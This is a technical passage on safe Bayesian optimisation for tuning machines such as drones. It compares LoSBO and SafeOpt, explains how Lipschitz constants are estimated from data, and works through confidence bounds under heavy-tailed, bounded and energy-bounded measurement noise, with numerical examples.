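Control engineers used bounds of this kind long before LoSBO. Mario Milanese and Carlo Novara popularised them in 2004 as set-membership identification, which considers every function that is compatible with the readings, L and E. All such functions lie between two limits at each setting x:

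maxᵢ ( yᵢ − E − L · d(xᵢ, x) ) ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ ( yᵢ + E + L · d(xᵢ, x) ).

LoSBO certifies the settings where the lower limit is at least h. In 2014, Jan-Peter Calliess extended the approach to Hölder continuous functions, whose change is limited by a power of the distance. Control engineers call his version kinky inference. LoSBO's proof also works with this limit, and with any other known limit on how far the score can fall over a given distance.

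With only L and E assumed, no rule can guarantee the safety of a setting where the lower limit is below h, because the lower limit could itself be the true function. It never changes faster than L, and it is within E of every reading. At xᵢ it is at least yᵢ − E by construction, and it is at most the true f, which is at most yᵢ + E there. Guaranteeing the safety of more settings would require more information about f, such as a norm bound.

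### The price of bounded noise

LoSBO's guarantee requires an upper limit on the noise, while SafeOpt allows normal noise, which has no such limit. LoSBO's proof uses only a limit on errors that make a reading too high, so a gust that makes the drone fly worse than it should can delay exploration but cannot cause LoSBO to certify an unsafe setting as safe. Fiedler and colleagues also allow the limit to differ between settings and over time.

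An engineer with sub-Gaussian noise can still use the rule for a run of fixed length if she accepts a failure probability δ. The chance that one error exceeds E is at most exp(−E²/(2R²)), so setting E = R√(2 ln(n/δ)) keeps the chance that any of n flights has an error above E to at most δ, however the algorithm chooses the flights. With R = 0.1, n = 30 and δ = 0.1, E is 0.34. The first flight in the example then certifies gains within 0.58 of the seed instead of 0.7, still without a kernel or B.

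Repeated readings improve LoSBO's lower bound only when a new reading is higher than all the earlier ones, because LoSBO does not average them the way a GP does. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and E = 0.1, the best lower bound after nine flights at one gain is on average 0.02 below the true score. With E = 0.2, the bound is always at least 0.1 below the true score, so a gain that scores less than 0.1 above the threshold never helps to certify its neighbours.

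### Exploration

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt, under its assumptions, eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues have no such theorem for LoSBO. In SafeOpt, narrowing the band at a setting also raises the lower bound that certifies its neighbours, and the proof depends on this. In LoSBO, the GP's band can narrow without certifying anything. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some pathological cases, but they report that they never saw this in their experiments. They add that an engineer can adjust β if the search performs poorly.

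A related algorithm, CoLSafe, does have such a proof. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) assume a known L and sub-Gaussian noise, but no norm bound. CoLSafe estimates the score at a setting by a weighted average of readings taken within a distance λ. The scores at those settings differ from the score being estimated by at most Lλ, so the error is at most Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stays safe, stops after finitely many trials and returns a setting close to the best one it can safely reach.

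The term Lλ never shrinks, however many readings the algorithm collects. In tests on a robot arm, L was 1.75 and λ was 0.5, so the band always extended at least 0.875 to each side. This is consistent with simulations by Baumann and colleagues, in which CoLSafe's safe set was larger than SafeOpt's at first but had stopped growing by trial 60, while SafeOpt's kept growing and was larger after 400 trials. They caution that the result depends on the kernels and parameters they chose.

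### Many parameters

LoSBO's safe set consists of the seeds and a ball around each tried setting, with radius (y − E − h)/L. A ball of radius 0.3 covers 28 per cent of a unit square, but only 0.4 per cent of a unit cube in six dimensions and about 0.0015 per cent in ten. L also tends to grow with the number of parameters. If the score can change at a rate of up to 2 along each axis, L must be 2.8 for two parameters and 4.9 for six.

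SafeOpt and LoSBO also search a grid, which is impractical beyond about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed LoS-GP-UCB, which removes the grid but leaves the balls the same size. It runs a standard local search from several starting points inside each ball to find the certified setting whose band reaches highest. On functions of one parameter, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues also reported excellent performance on functions of two, six and ten parameters, but compared it there only with random search.

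### Is L easier to know than B?

Fiedler and colleagues defend L because engineers can interpret it. L is the largest rate at which the score changes, and engineers may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Baumann and colleagues also find L more intuitive than a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that L and the noise limit are just as unknown as B, and that L is similarly hard to estimate.

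An engineer can check a proposed L against what she knows about the machine, which she can't do with an RKHS norm bound such as B = 10. But her estimate of L can still be wrong, for example if the machine has a resonance she has never seen. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a very cautious L stops exploration, as a very cautious B does, but reply that this problem seems unavoidable with any numerical assumption made in advance.

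The objection that one global bound must also cover the unsafe region is weaker for L than for B, at least on a continuous range, because the safety proof needs the slope limit only where the score is at or above the threshold. Suppose LoSBO certified an unsafe point x' from x. On the straight line from x to x', the score first reaches h at some point z before x'. If the slope is at most L between x and z, then f(x) − h is at most L · d(x, z), which is less than L · d(x, x'). But LoSBO certifies x' only if f(x) − h is at least L · d(x, x'), so it could not have certified x'.

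A cliff that begins in the safe region does matter. In the earlier example, the score is 1 up to a gain of 1 and falls to −1 by 1.1, so L must be at least 20. Even with L = 20 and exact readings, each flight certifies only the next 0.05 of gain as safe, so the algorithm needs about 20 flights to cross a range where the score never changes.

An L that is too small can do more harm in LoSBO than in SafeOpt. Suppose the engineer assumes L = 2 in the first example, but the score can fall at a rate of 2.5. The reading of 1.5 means the true score at gain 0 is at least 1.4. SafeOpt's next trial uses a gain of at most 0.4, where the true score is still at least 0.4, because its band happens to be wide enough to make up for the error in L. LoSBO may fly at a gain of 0.7, where the true score could be −0.35, which is a crash.

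## Can a Lipschitz constant be learned from data?

An engineer who cannot derive L from physics or a simulation can try to estimate it from past flights. The natural estimate is the largest slope between any two readings, |yᵢ − yⱼ| / d(xᵢ, xⱼ), but it can be too high or too low.

### The largest observed slope

Suppose a drone's true score f falls by 1 per unit of gain, except between gains of 0.55 and 0.65, where it falls by 6 per unit. The smallest valid L is 6. Exact readings at gains 0, 0.5 and 1 are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the steepest slope between any two of them, 2, is the estimate of L. This is a third of the true value because no two readings fall inside the steep stretch. With exact readings, the estimate can be too low but never too high, because f does change that fast on average between the two settings.

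Now suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. The reading at 0.5 is 0.08 too high, at 1.58. The engineer also flies at 0.51, where the reading is 0.08 too low, at 1.41. The two true scores differ by only 0.01, but the readings differ by 0.17, so the observed slope is 17. If the gains were 0.001 apart, the same errors would give a slope of 161. The estimate grows without limit as the gains get closer together, and an L that large stops exploration.

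### Raising the estimate above the data

In 1973, Roman Strongin proposed correcting the estimate by multiplying the largest slope by a factor greater than 1. His correction was for global optimisation, the search for a function's best value over a whole range. The three exact readings above would need a factor of at least 3. As with any smoothness bound, finite data cannot show which factor is large enough.

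Another option is to round up the largest observed slope. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) does this by taking the smallest value in a fixed list that no observed slope exceeds. With the list 1, 2, 4, 8, it would return 8 as soon as some pair showed a slope above 4, and 8 is valid for this drone. The paper proves that with random settings the estimate becomes valid after finitely many evaluations, but the data can't be used to tell when that has happened. Until then, an estimate that is too low wastes some evaluations in optimisation, but it can cause a crash in safe exploration.

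Wood and Zhang suggested in 1996 that the data themselves could determine how far to go beyond the largest slope. Their method, for functions of one parameter, has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of settings and record the largest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end point, to the recorded slopes. The fitted end point is the estimate of L.

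The method relies on a theorem that, as batches grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maxima can approach only three types. Of these, only the reverse Weibull must have a finite upper end point. If the batch maxima of the slopes follow it, that end point is L, and the fitted value can be larger than every slope in the data.

The fit still extrapolates only from slopes that appear in the batches. Suppose f has a narrow dip that takes up 0.01 per cent of the range. If the engineer draws 1,000 random settings, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all miss the dip. The batches and the fitted end point are then the same as they would be without the dip, however steep its sides are.

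### Subtracting the noise

Two readings that are each wrong by at most E can differ by at most 2E more than the true scores do. Novara and colleagues (2013) therefore used

max over pairs of ( |yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E ) / d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with 0 as the smallest possible value. On the four noisy readings above, with E = 0.1, the pair that gave a slope of 17 no longer counts, because 0.17 is less than 0.2. The estimate falls to 1.76. The correction removes the overestimate and leaves the underestimate, since the true value is still 6.

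The result is sensitive to E. If the engineer had assumed E = 0.05, the estimate would have been 7, and closer flights would push it up without limit. If E is too large, the estimate stays below L however many readings she takes. In *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, Huang (2023) tested the estimator with a noise limit 20 per cent too high, and the estimate showed no sign of converging to the true constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a version that also allows for errors in the settings, by adding twice the largest such error to the distance in the denominator.

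Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, turned the corrected slope into a running estimate, and published the method with colleagues in 2020. The estimate rises only when a new reading is inconsistent with it, so it is always the smallest constant that fits all the readings and the noise limit. One test used the function |cos(2πx)| + x with noise uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the limit on how much f could change grew with the square root of distance instead of distance itself. The estimated constant was 128 with no allowance for noise and 2.4 with the correct allowance, slightly below the true constant of about 2.57 between 0 and 1.

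Calliess proves that as readings fill the range, predictions based on the running estimate approach f to within twice the noise limit. This holds even if the estimated constant is too small, because every setting eventually has a reading close by. In simulations of an aircraft's rolling motion, a controller built on the method outperformed controllers based on GPs and neural networks. However, a guarantee about eventual predictions does not ensure that the thirtieth flight is safe. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) says a main drawback is that no estimate of this kind from a finite sample is an upper bound on the true constant.

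Random noise without a fixed limit leads to the same one-sided result. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), we can construct a lower confidence bound for L but not an upper one, unless every setting has been sampled. The paper suggests lowering the confidence level until the lower bound probably overshoots L. But a 5 per cent lower confidence bound is guaranteed only to stay below L at least 5 per cent of the time. It isn't guaranteed to exceed L the rest of the time, and it won't if the steep stretch lies between the samples.

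### How many measurements it takes

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) ask in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* how many measurements any method needs to estimate the constant. They assume that no second derivative of f exceeds a limit κ, so the slope cannot change too quickly.

Under that assumption, a rise of τ in the slope takes a distance of at least about τ/κ. To estimate L to within τ, the engineer must therefore measure in every cell of about that width, and a range with d parameters and sides of length M contains (Mκ/τ)^d such cells. The theorem gives a minimum of (Mκ/(20τ))^d exact measurements. With M = 1, κ = 100 and τ = 0.5, that is 10 measurements for one parameter, 100 for two and a million for six.

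Noise makes the problem much harder. Across one cell, an error of τ in the slope changes the score by only τ²/κ, which is 0.0025 in this example. If the noise is normal with standard deviation R, averaging it down to that size takes about R²κ²/τ⁴ readings, or 1,600 per cell when R = 0.1. Multiplying by the number of cells, and adding a logarithm to allow for flukes in any of them, gives a total that grows like

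R² M^d κ^(d+2) log(Mκ/τ) / τ^(d+4).

Huang and his co-authors prove that, for settings drawn uniformly at random, this rate is the best possible as τ shrinks. The table shows how many times more measurements the engineer needs to halve τ, ignoring the logarithm.

| Parameters | Exact readings | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

They also give a method that reaches both rates. It divides the range into cells, fits a plane to the readings in each cell by least squares, and takes the slope of the steepest plane as its estimate. It needs no noise limit, and it is quicker to compute because it does not compare every pair of readings. On a test function with three parameters, Huang found that it took 8.5 seconds to get within 0.5 of the true constant, compared with about 4,000 seconds for the corrected largest slope.

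With n exact measurements, the engineer can also get a guaranteed upper bound on L by adding a margin proportional to Mκ/n^(1/d) to the estimate. This requires knowing κ, which is unlikely if she cannot bound the slope itself. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) also assumes bounded second derivatives to estimate L, but its algorithm does not need the value of the bound.

Some results replace κ with a probability. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* uses a classical theorem under which (1/p) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough, with probability 1 − δ, for an estimated Lipschitz constant to fail on at most a fraction p of fresh samples. For p = δ = 0.01, that is 461 samples. The paper concludes that the estimate is then close to the true constant, but this doesn't follow. The theorem limits how often fresh data exceed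 the estimate but not by how much, so the function could be arbitrarily steep in a region that affects 1 per cent of samples.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), which presents a method for finding safe controllers from data, gives a more direct bound. With n uniform random samples and d parameters, the probability of missing the steepest slope by more than a tolerance τ is at most 3 exp(−c n τ^(2d−1)), where c is a constant. Halving τ while keeping the same bound takes 8 times as many samples for two parameters and 2,048 times as many for six.

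All these counts assume that the engineer may sample the whole range, including the settings that crash the drone.

### A planner that relies on an estimated constant

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) base a safety certificate on an estimated Lipschitz constant. They train a neural network g to predict a robot's next state from its current state and control input, then estimate the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, where f is the robot's true behaviour. This is sensible because a good model's error changes slowly even when the robot's own response changes quickly.

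The estimate defines a region in which the planner may trust the network. If every point of the region lies within a distance b of some training point, and the error at the training points is at most e, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

L_err · b + e,

where L_err is the constant for the error. In a small illustration with b = 0.363, e = 0.116 and L_err = 0.192, the network's predictions are off by at most 0.186. The planner stays inside the trusted region and keeps every planned state at least this margin away from obstacles. It also accepts a step only if the controller can cancel the accumulated error in one move, so errors don't build up along the path.

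Knuth and colleagues obtain L_err by the extreme-value method, using samples they did not train on. They test whether the reverse Weibull distribution fits, and add a margin to the fitted end point. They ran the planner on two simulated systems among others, with these results:

| | System with two state variables | Quadrotor with six |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 9,000 | 9 million |
| Further samples to estimate L_err | 1,000 | 1 million |
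| Fitted end point | 0.117 | 0.205 |
| Margin added | 0.0007 | 0.011 |
| Guaranteed limit on tracking error | 0.215 | 0.134 |
| Largest tracking error observed | 0.199 | about 0.01 |

The quadrotor also flew 500 different plans around obstacles without a collision. When a standard planner used the same kind of network but ignored the error bound, the quadrotor could not follow its plan and collided.

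The method estimates three constants, one for the error and two for parts of the network. Each estimate is meant to be high enough with probability 0.975, so the stated probability that the whole certificate holds is 0.975³, or about 93 per cent. That figure accounts for the statistical uncertainty in fitting the end points. Knuth and colleagues note that it is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. It also assumes independent random samples from the region and a deterministic system. The goodness-of-fit test can reject the reverse Weibull distribution but cannot confirm it.

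The 93 per cent measures little of the risk, as the margins show. In the smaller system the margin was 0.6 per cent of the estimate, and raising the probability from 97.5 to 99.9 per cent would have raised the estimate only from 0.1177 to 0.1181. Lowering δ to get a much higher probability likewise barely increased SafeOpt's multiplier. If f has a steep stretch that the samples missed, neither margin is nearly large enough.

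A follow-up, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), also bases its trusted region on an estimate of the error's Lipschitz constant that is valid with a given probability. The number of samples matters for both. A million random trials are easy to run in a simulator, but the drone in the first example of safe tuning made 30 flights.

### When the function is a neural network

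Two of the three constants that Knuth and colleagues estimated belong to the network g. Because g is known, an engineer can compute a valid Lipschitz constant for it from its weights, without any samples.

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to every entry. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the product of the layers' operator norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network.

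The product of the layers' operator norms is always a valid Lipschitz bound, but it is often loose. For example, a network could have one input x and two hidden units that each compute max(0, 10x), with an output equal to the first unit minus 0.9 times the second. The operator norms are 14.1 and 1.35, so the bound is 19, but the two units nearly cancel and the network's slope never exceeds 1.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Convex optimisation gives tighter valid bounds than the product of the norms but takes more computation. Knuth and colleagues could not scale the tight method to their networks, one of which had a hidden layer of 4,000 units, so they estimated those two constants by sampling as well. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) samples a network's slopes to estimate how quickly its output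 can change locally. Sampling a network is safe and noise-free, so an engineer can take as many samples as computing time allows. The largest sampled slope is still only a lower bound on the true constant, whereas the product of the norms is an upper bound.

A Lipschitz bound computed from a network's weights applies to the network, not to the machine it models. If L_g is valid for the network and L_err for the error, then L_g + L_err is valid for f. The weights determine L_g but contain no information about L_err beyond what the training data gave them. In the example of the drone score with a hidden dip between two samples, a network could fit the samples perfectly, and a proof from its weights could show that its slope never exceeds 1, even though the drone's score has a slope of 10 in the dip.

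Control engineers have sometimes skipped this step. In 2004, Milanese and Novara suggested fitting a model to the data and using the model's Lipschitz constant as an estimate of the system's. Calliess objected that nobody had analysed how errors in such an estimate affect the predictions.

A network's weights are informative when the network itself is being certified. If a network acts as the drone's controller, for example, a bound computed from its weights limits how sharply its commands can change when a sensor reading changes slightly. The bound does not cover how the drone responds to those commands, which depends on the drone itself.

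### Estimating from inside the safe region

As with the norm bound, the readings that would reveal the right L may lie outside the region that the algorithm can safely sample.

Suppose a drone scores 1.5 at gain 0 and the safety threshold is 0. The score falls by 0.5 per unit of gain up to 0.8 and by 5 per unit after that, so gains above 1.02 crash the drone. The engineer starts with exact readings at gains 0 and 0.1. She uses LoSBO's rule, which certifies every gain within score/L of a tried one, but she estimates the Lipschitz constant L from the data.

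- The seeds score 1.5 and 1.45, so the largest slope is 0.5. With L = 0.5 the rule certifies gains up to 3, and the next flight may crash.
- With a safety factor of 4, L is 2 and the rule certifies gains up to 0.825. She flies there and reads 0.975, which is safe.
- The largest slope in the data is now 0.66. Four times that is 2.62, so the rule certifies gains up to 1.2, where the true score is −0.89.

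The flight at 0.825 had already passed the start of the steep part, but the slope was gentle over most of the distance from the previous reading, so the average slope hardly rose. A factor of 10 would have kept every flight safe, but the first two readings give no reason to choose 10 over 4.

Local constants can make a large L less restrictive. Here the engineer could use 0.5 for gains below 0.8 and 5 above it, and cross the gentle part quickly. Huang mentions Sergeyev (1995), who estimates local constants for global optimisation, and Blaas and colleagues (2019), who use them in predictions from Lipschitz bounds. For safe exploration, though, the engineer would also have to know where the steep part begins.

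An estimate of the RKHS norm bound B can replace an estimate of L, but then one error affects two safeguards. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, the estimate of B sets both the width of the confidence band and, through the kernel distance, the slope limit in the safety rule. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, that slope limit is at most √3 · B/ℓ. If the estimate of B is too low, the band and the slope limit both shrink, and no independent L restricts which points the algorithm treats as safe.

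The same paper's example of a state multiplied by a at every step also shows how abruptly a slope can change. The state shrinks at a = 0.9999 and grows at a = 1.0001. Suppose the state starts at 1 and the score is minus its size after 100,000 steps. For any a up to 0.999, the final state is smaller than 10⁻⁴³, so an engineer who explores there reads a score of 0 every time and estimates a slope of 0. But the score changes at a rate of 4.5 per unit of a at a = 0.9999, 100,000 at a = 1, and 2.2 billion at a = 1.0001.

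## What if the noise is heavy-tailed, bounded or adversarial?

Every certificate so far also depends on an assumption about measurement errors. SafeOpt's confidence band requires sub-Gaussian noise with a known constant R, and LoSBO requires a known limit E on each error. Real measurements sometimes violate both assumptions, for example when a radar returns a false echo, a gust hits one flight in a hundred, or someone tampers with the data.

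### Where the premise enters the proof

The prediction error has a bias part and a noise part. The bound on the bias part, B·σ(x), doesn't depend on the noise, so it holds for any sensor noise. The noise part depends on the quantity Q, which the proof bounds using the imaginary gambler. That argument requires that the gambler's wealth not grow on average.

Each bet multiplies the wealth by exp(gε/R − g²/2), where g is the size of the bet and ε is the noise. Sub-Gaussian noise keeps the average of this factor at or below 1. If the noise is normal but its standard deviation is 2R, the average is exp(1.5g²), so the average wealth grows and Ville's inequality no longer applies. If the noise follows a Student's t distribution, whose tails fall off as a power of the error, the average is infinite for every nonzero bet and every R.

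An engineer can learn little about such tails from thirty flights. Suppose the noise has a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and scale 0.1. An error above 1.7 then occurs about once in 4,500 flights, so she will probably never see one while choosing R. Under normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the chance of such an error is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

### What one bad reading does

In the first example, with B = 2, L = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0, the first flight at gain 0 returned 1.5 and SafeOpt certified gains up to 0.4. If the true score at gain 0 is only 0.3 and a sensor fault added 1.2, SafeOpt still certifies the same range and flies at one end of it. A function of norm 2 that scores 0.3 at gain 0 can score as low as −0.48 at gain 0.4, which is a crash.

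Nine more readings of 0.3 at gain 0 would expose the fault. The new band there would run from 0.25 to 0.59, while the first ran from 0.99 to 1.98. Since the two don't overlap, at least one premise must be false. But nothing in SafeOpt calls for repeating the seed flight nine times, and the dangerous flight comes next.

A later fault must be larger to do the same damage. The table compares ten readings of 0.3 at gain 0 with nine readings of 0.3 and one of 10.

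| | Ten good readings | Nine good readings, one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at gain 0 | 0.30 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Lower end of the band | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| Distance certified by the Lipschitz rule | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The standard deviation is the same in both columns because its formula doesn't use the readings, so the band has moved by almost 1 without widening. A simple check would catch this error, since a reading of 10 contradicts B = 2, but the GP formulas include no such check. With ten flights at one gain, any single error above about 1.7 moves the band far enough that it no longer contains the true score.

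*Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) demonstrates the effect on a function with values between 0 and 1. The noise was +10 or −10 with equal chance at one random setting and zero everywhere else. After 10,000 rounds, GP-UCB still estimated the function poorly. But noise of ±10 is sub-Gaussian with R = 10, so the theorem would have covered it with a much larger multiplier than the ln t used in the experiment. The demonstration therefore shows what happens when the assumed R is far too small, which is also how heavy-tailed noise causes errors in a short run.

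### Discarding large readings

One remedy is to truncate the readings. In round t, the algorithm replaces any reading whose absolute value exceeds a cut-off bₜ with zero, then runs GP-UCB as usual. This assumes that, for some α between 0 and 1, the average of |y|^(1+α) is at most a known number v, where y is the reading. With α = 1, v limits the average squared reading, and the cut-off is √v · t^(1/4). In the demonstration with noise of ±10, truncation gave an almost accurate estimate and a band that contained f everywhere.

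The proof splits the error in a truncated reading into two pieces:

1. The truncated reading minus its own average is at most 2bₜ in size. Bounded noise is sub-Gaussian, so the gambler's argument applies to this piece with 2bₜ in place of R.
2. Truncation also shifts the average, because it removes large values. The limit v keeps this shift below v/bₜ^α, and the sum of all the shifts grows slowly enough to fit into the multiplier.

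The new multiplier is B + (3bₜ/√λ) · √( log det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains f at every setting and in every round, however the algorithm chose its settings. SafeOpt could therefore use this band without changing its safety argument. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove only regret bounds with it, and their algorithm has no safe set.

The band is too wide to be useful for a drone. Suppose the score stays between −2 and 2 and the noise variance is at most 0.03, so that v = 4.03 is valid. With λ = 1 and ten flights at one gain, the band extends about 9 to each side of the prediction, although the engineer already knows the score to within 2. Narrowing it to 0.5 takes about nine million flights, compared with one flight for the sub-Gaussian band in the first example.

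Their second algorithm approximates the kernel with m features and truncates separately along each one. For noise with finite variance, the cut-off then no longer grows with t, but the multiplier gains a factor of √m. With the 32 features in their experiments, the same calculation gives about 150,000 flights, ignoring the approximation error. These theorems were designed to get the growth rate of regret right, and for the squared-exponential kernel, the second algorithm's regret bound matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

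Other estimators also resist outliers, such as the median of several group averages, and bandit researchers have adopted several of them. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) uses a robust estimator in an algorithm that works in phases and drops settings that look poor. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, two gains and finite variance, its regret bound grows like T^0.7 over T trials. The earlier bound the paper lists for this case grows like T^1.15, which is uninformative because regret cannot grow faster than T. These results don't help with safety, because the algorithm tries settings widely and has to fly the bad ones before it can drop them.

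### Narrower bands, if the flights are fixed beforehand

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) bounds the bias and noise parts of the error separately. The bias bound is B·‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the norm from the first proof and is never larger than σ(x). For the noise, the paper bounds Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ at each point of a fine grid, using whatever the engineer knows about the noise, and adds a small term for the points in between. In the usual theorem, the noise term is proportional to σ, so it is large far from the data, even though the weights wᵢ there are close to zero and noise has little effect.

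Suppose nine flights at one gain, noise of size 0.1, 1,000 grid points and δ = 0.1. The noise part of the half-width, leaving out the term for the points in between, depends on the premise as follows:

- With sub-Gaussian noise it is 0.15.
- With sub-exponential noise, whose tails fall like exp(−x) and which includes chi-squared noise, it is 0.24 if both of its constants are 0.1.
- If the engineer knows only the variance, it is 4.7.

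Moderately heavy tails thus widen the band only a little. If only the variance is known, the band widens far more, because the proof then has to use Chebyshev's inequality, and the band's width grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of with the logarithm of that number.

In Teutsch and colleagues' simulations with bounded noise, their new band was narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the number of parameters. However, they assume that the settings are fixed in advance and do not depend on earlier readings, so their bands do not cover a run of SafeOpt, although they name safe Bayesian optimisation as an application.

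Modifying the bet can also repair the gambler's argument for heavy tails, without planning the flights. Chugg and Ramdas list several cases in which a modified bet still never gains on average. If the noise is symmetric around zero, for example, the factor exp(gε − g²ε²/2) averages at most 1, even if the noise has no finite variance. The penalty g²ε²/2 now depends on the error that actually occurred, so an outlier widens the bound. Their inequalities hold for finitely many features, and Chugg and Ramdas give no safety theorem. An engineer would also have to compute the errors for each candidate function, because she sees the readings and not the noise.

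### A safety theorem for heavy tails

Most theorems for safe exploration still assume sub-Gaussian noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* replaces the fixed norm bound B with an estimate but keeps this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* drops it and instead requires that a computer can sample from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails and may vary between settings.

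In round t, the algorithm draws a batch of artificial errors and takes the largest as a limit ε̄ₜ on the real error in that round. The batch is large enough that, with confidence 1 − κ over the draws in all rounds, the real error exceeds the limit with probability at most ν in each round. The paper uses ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which requires 71 draws in the first round and 135 in the thirtieth. The multiplier is then

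β = ‖f‖ + √(c/λ) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²),

where c is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel matrix. For the rest, the algorithm follows SafeOpt, with the kernel distance in place of L.

The theorem guarantees with probability 0.9 that every round is safe. Its proof needs all the errors so far to stay below their limits together, but each real error is only known to stay below its own limit with probability at least 0.9. On that basis alone, the chance that 30 independent errors all stay below their limits could be as low as 4 per cent. In practice the band would fail far less often, because it adds up the largest error from every batch. Dividing ν by 30 closes the gap. This requires a few thousand draws per round, which takes very little computing time, but it roughly triples the limits for t-distributed noise with three degrees of freedom.

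Even without that repair, the band is wide. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, B = 2, λ = 0.01 and 30 flights at one gain, the multiplier is about 17, compared with 5.5 for the sub-Gaussian theorem, so the half-width at that gain is 0.31 instead of 0.10. More flights would not bring the half-width below about 0.27, the typical size of ε̄, because the sum of the limits grows as fast as averaging shrinks σ.

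In the paper's heavy-tailed test, a classic sub-Gaussian algorithm tried an unsafe setting and the new one did not. But the classic algorithm's sub-Gaussian constant R was set to 10⁻⁵, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1. An R 10,000 times too small would also have been wrong for normal noise, so the test does not separate the effect of heavy tails from that of a bad R. In a simulation of a robot arm with normal noise, the new algorithm ran 200 trials without a violation.

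### Noise with a limit and no distribution

An engineer who can bound the errors doesn't need to assume a distribution for them. In *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020) start from the bound for exact scores, P(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²), where P(x) is the power function. They then add the most that errors of size at most E can change the fitted curve at x, which is E times the sum of the absolute interpolation weights.

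That sum can be large when two settings lie close together. Suppose B = 2, E = 0.1, the length scale is 1 and there is one reading at gain 0.1. The simpler bound, which leaves out ‖s‖, gives a half-width of 0.86 at gain 0.5. A second reading at gain 0 reduces P from 0.38 to 0.13, but the weights become −3.6 and 4.5, and the half-width rises to 1.08 because extrapolating from two nearby noisy points magnifies their errors.

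The engineer can keep the old band as well, since f must lie in both. But the bound depends on how the settings are arranged. In a test with 625 readings of a function of two parameters, the average bound was 2.10 when the readings formed a grid and 3.60 when their positions were random. Adding 44 readings along the border lowered the random arrangement's average to 2.66. Safe exploration collects readings in clusters at the edge of a safe set, which is an unfavourable arrangement, and it cannot add readings along the far border.

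### The tightest possible band

The narrowest band that such premises allow is the answer to an optimisation problem. For the upper end at a setting x, find the largest value of f(x) over all functions f and all errors ε₁, …, εₙ that satisfy

- f(xᵢ) + εᵢ = yᵢ for every reading
- ‖f‖ ≤ B
- ε₁² + … + εₙ² ≤ W².

The last line limits the total energy of the noise. The lower end is the smallest value of f(x) under the same conditions. No valid band can be narrower, because a function that attains either end could be the true one.

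*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem from a search over infinitely many functions to a search over a single number.

1. Pick any λ > 0 and merge the two limits into one: ‖f‖² + Σᵢ εᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + W²/λ. Every pair of f and errors that meets both limits also meets the merged one, so the merged problem gives a valid band, though perhaps a wider one.
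2. Split the pair by Pythagoras' theorem, as in the case of exact scores. One part is the smallest pair that reproduces the readings, and its squared size is yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. Its function is the GP prediction μ. The other part is invisible in the data and can change f(x) by at most its size times σ(x).
3. The merged band is therefore μ(x) ± β σ(x), with β² = B² + W²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.
4. The band for the original problem is the narrowest of these. Lahr and colleagues prove that minimising the upper end over λ gives exactly the largest possible f(x), and the lower end works the same way.

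The formula looks like SafeOpt's band, but here every value of λ gives a band that certainly contains f. The engineer can therefore choose λ after seeing the data, and choose it separately for each x, whereas the probabilistic theorem requires her to fix it beforehand.

With one reading of 1.5 at gain 0, B = 2 and W = 0.1, the best λ at gain 0 tends to 0 and puts the lower end of the band at 1.4. At gain 0.5, the best λ is about 0.024 and the lower end is 0.56. The band stays above the threshold of 0 up to a gain of 0.82. In the earlier comparison on the same grid, LoSBO reached a gain of 0.7 and SafeOpt without L reached 0.2.

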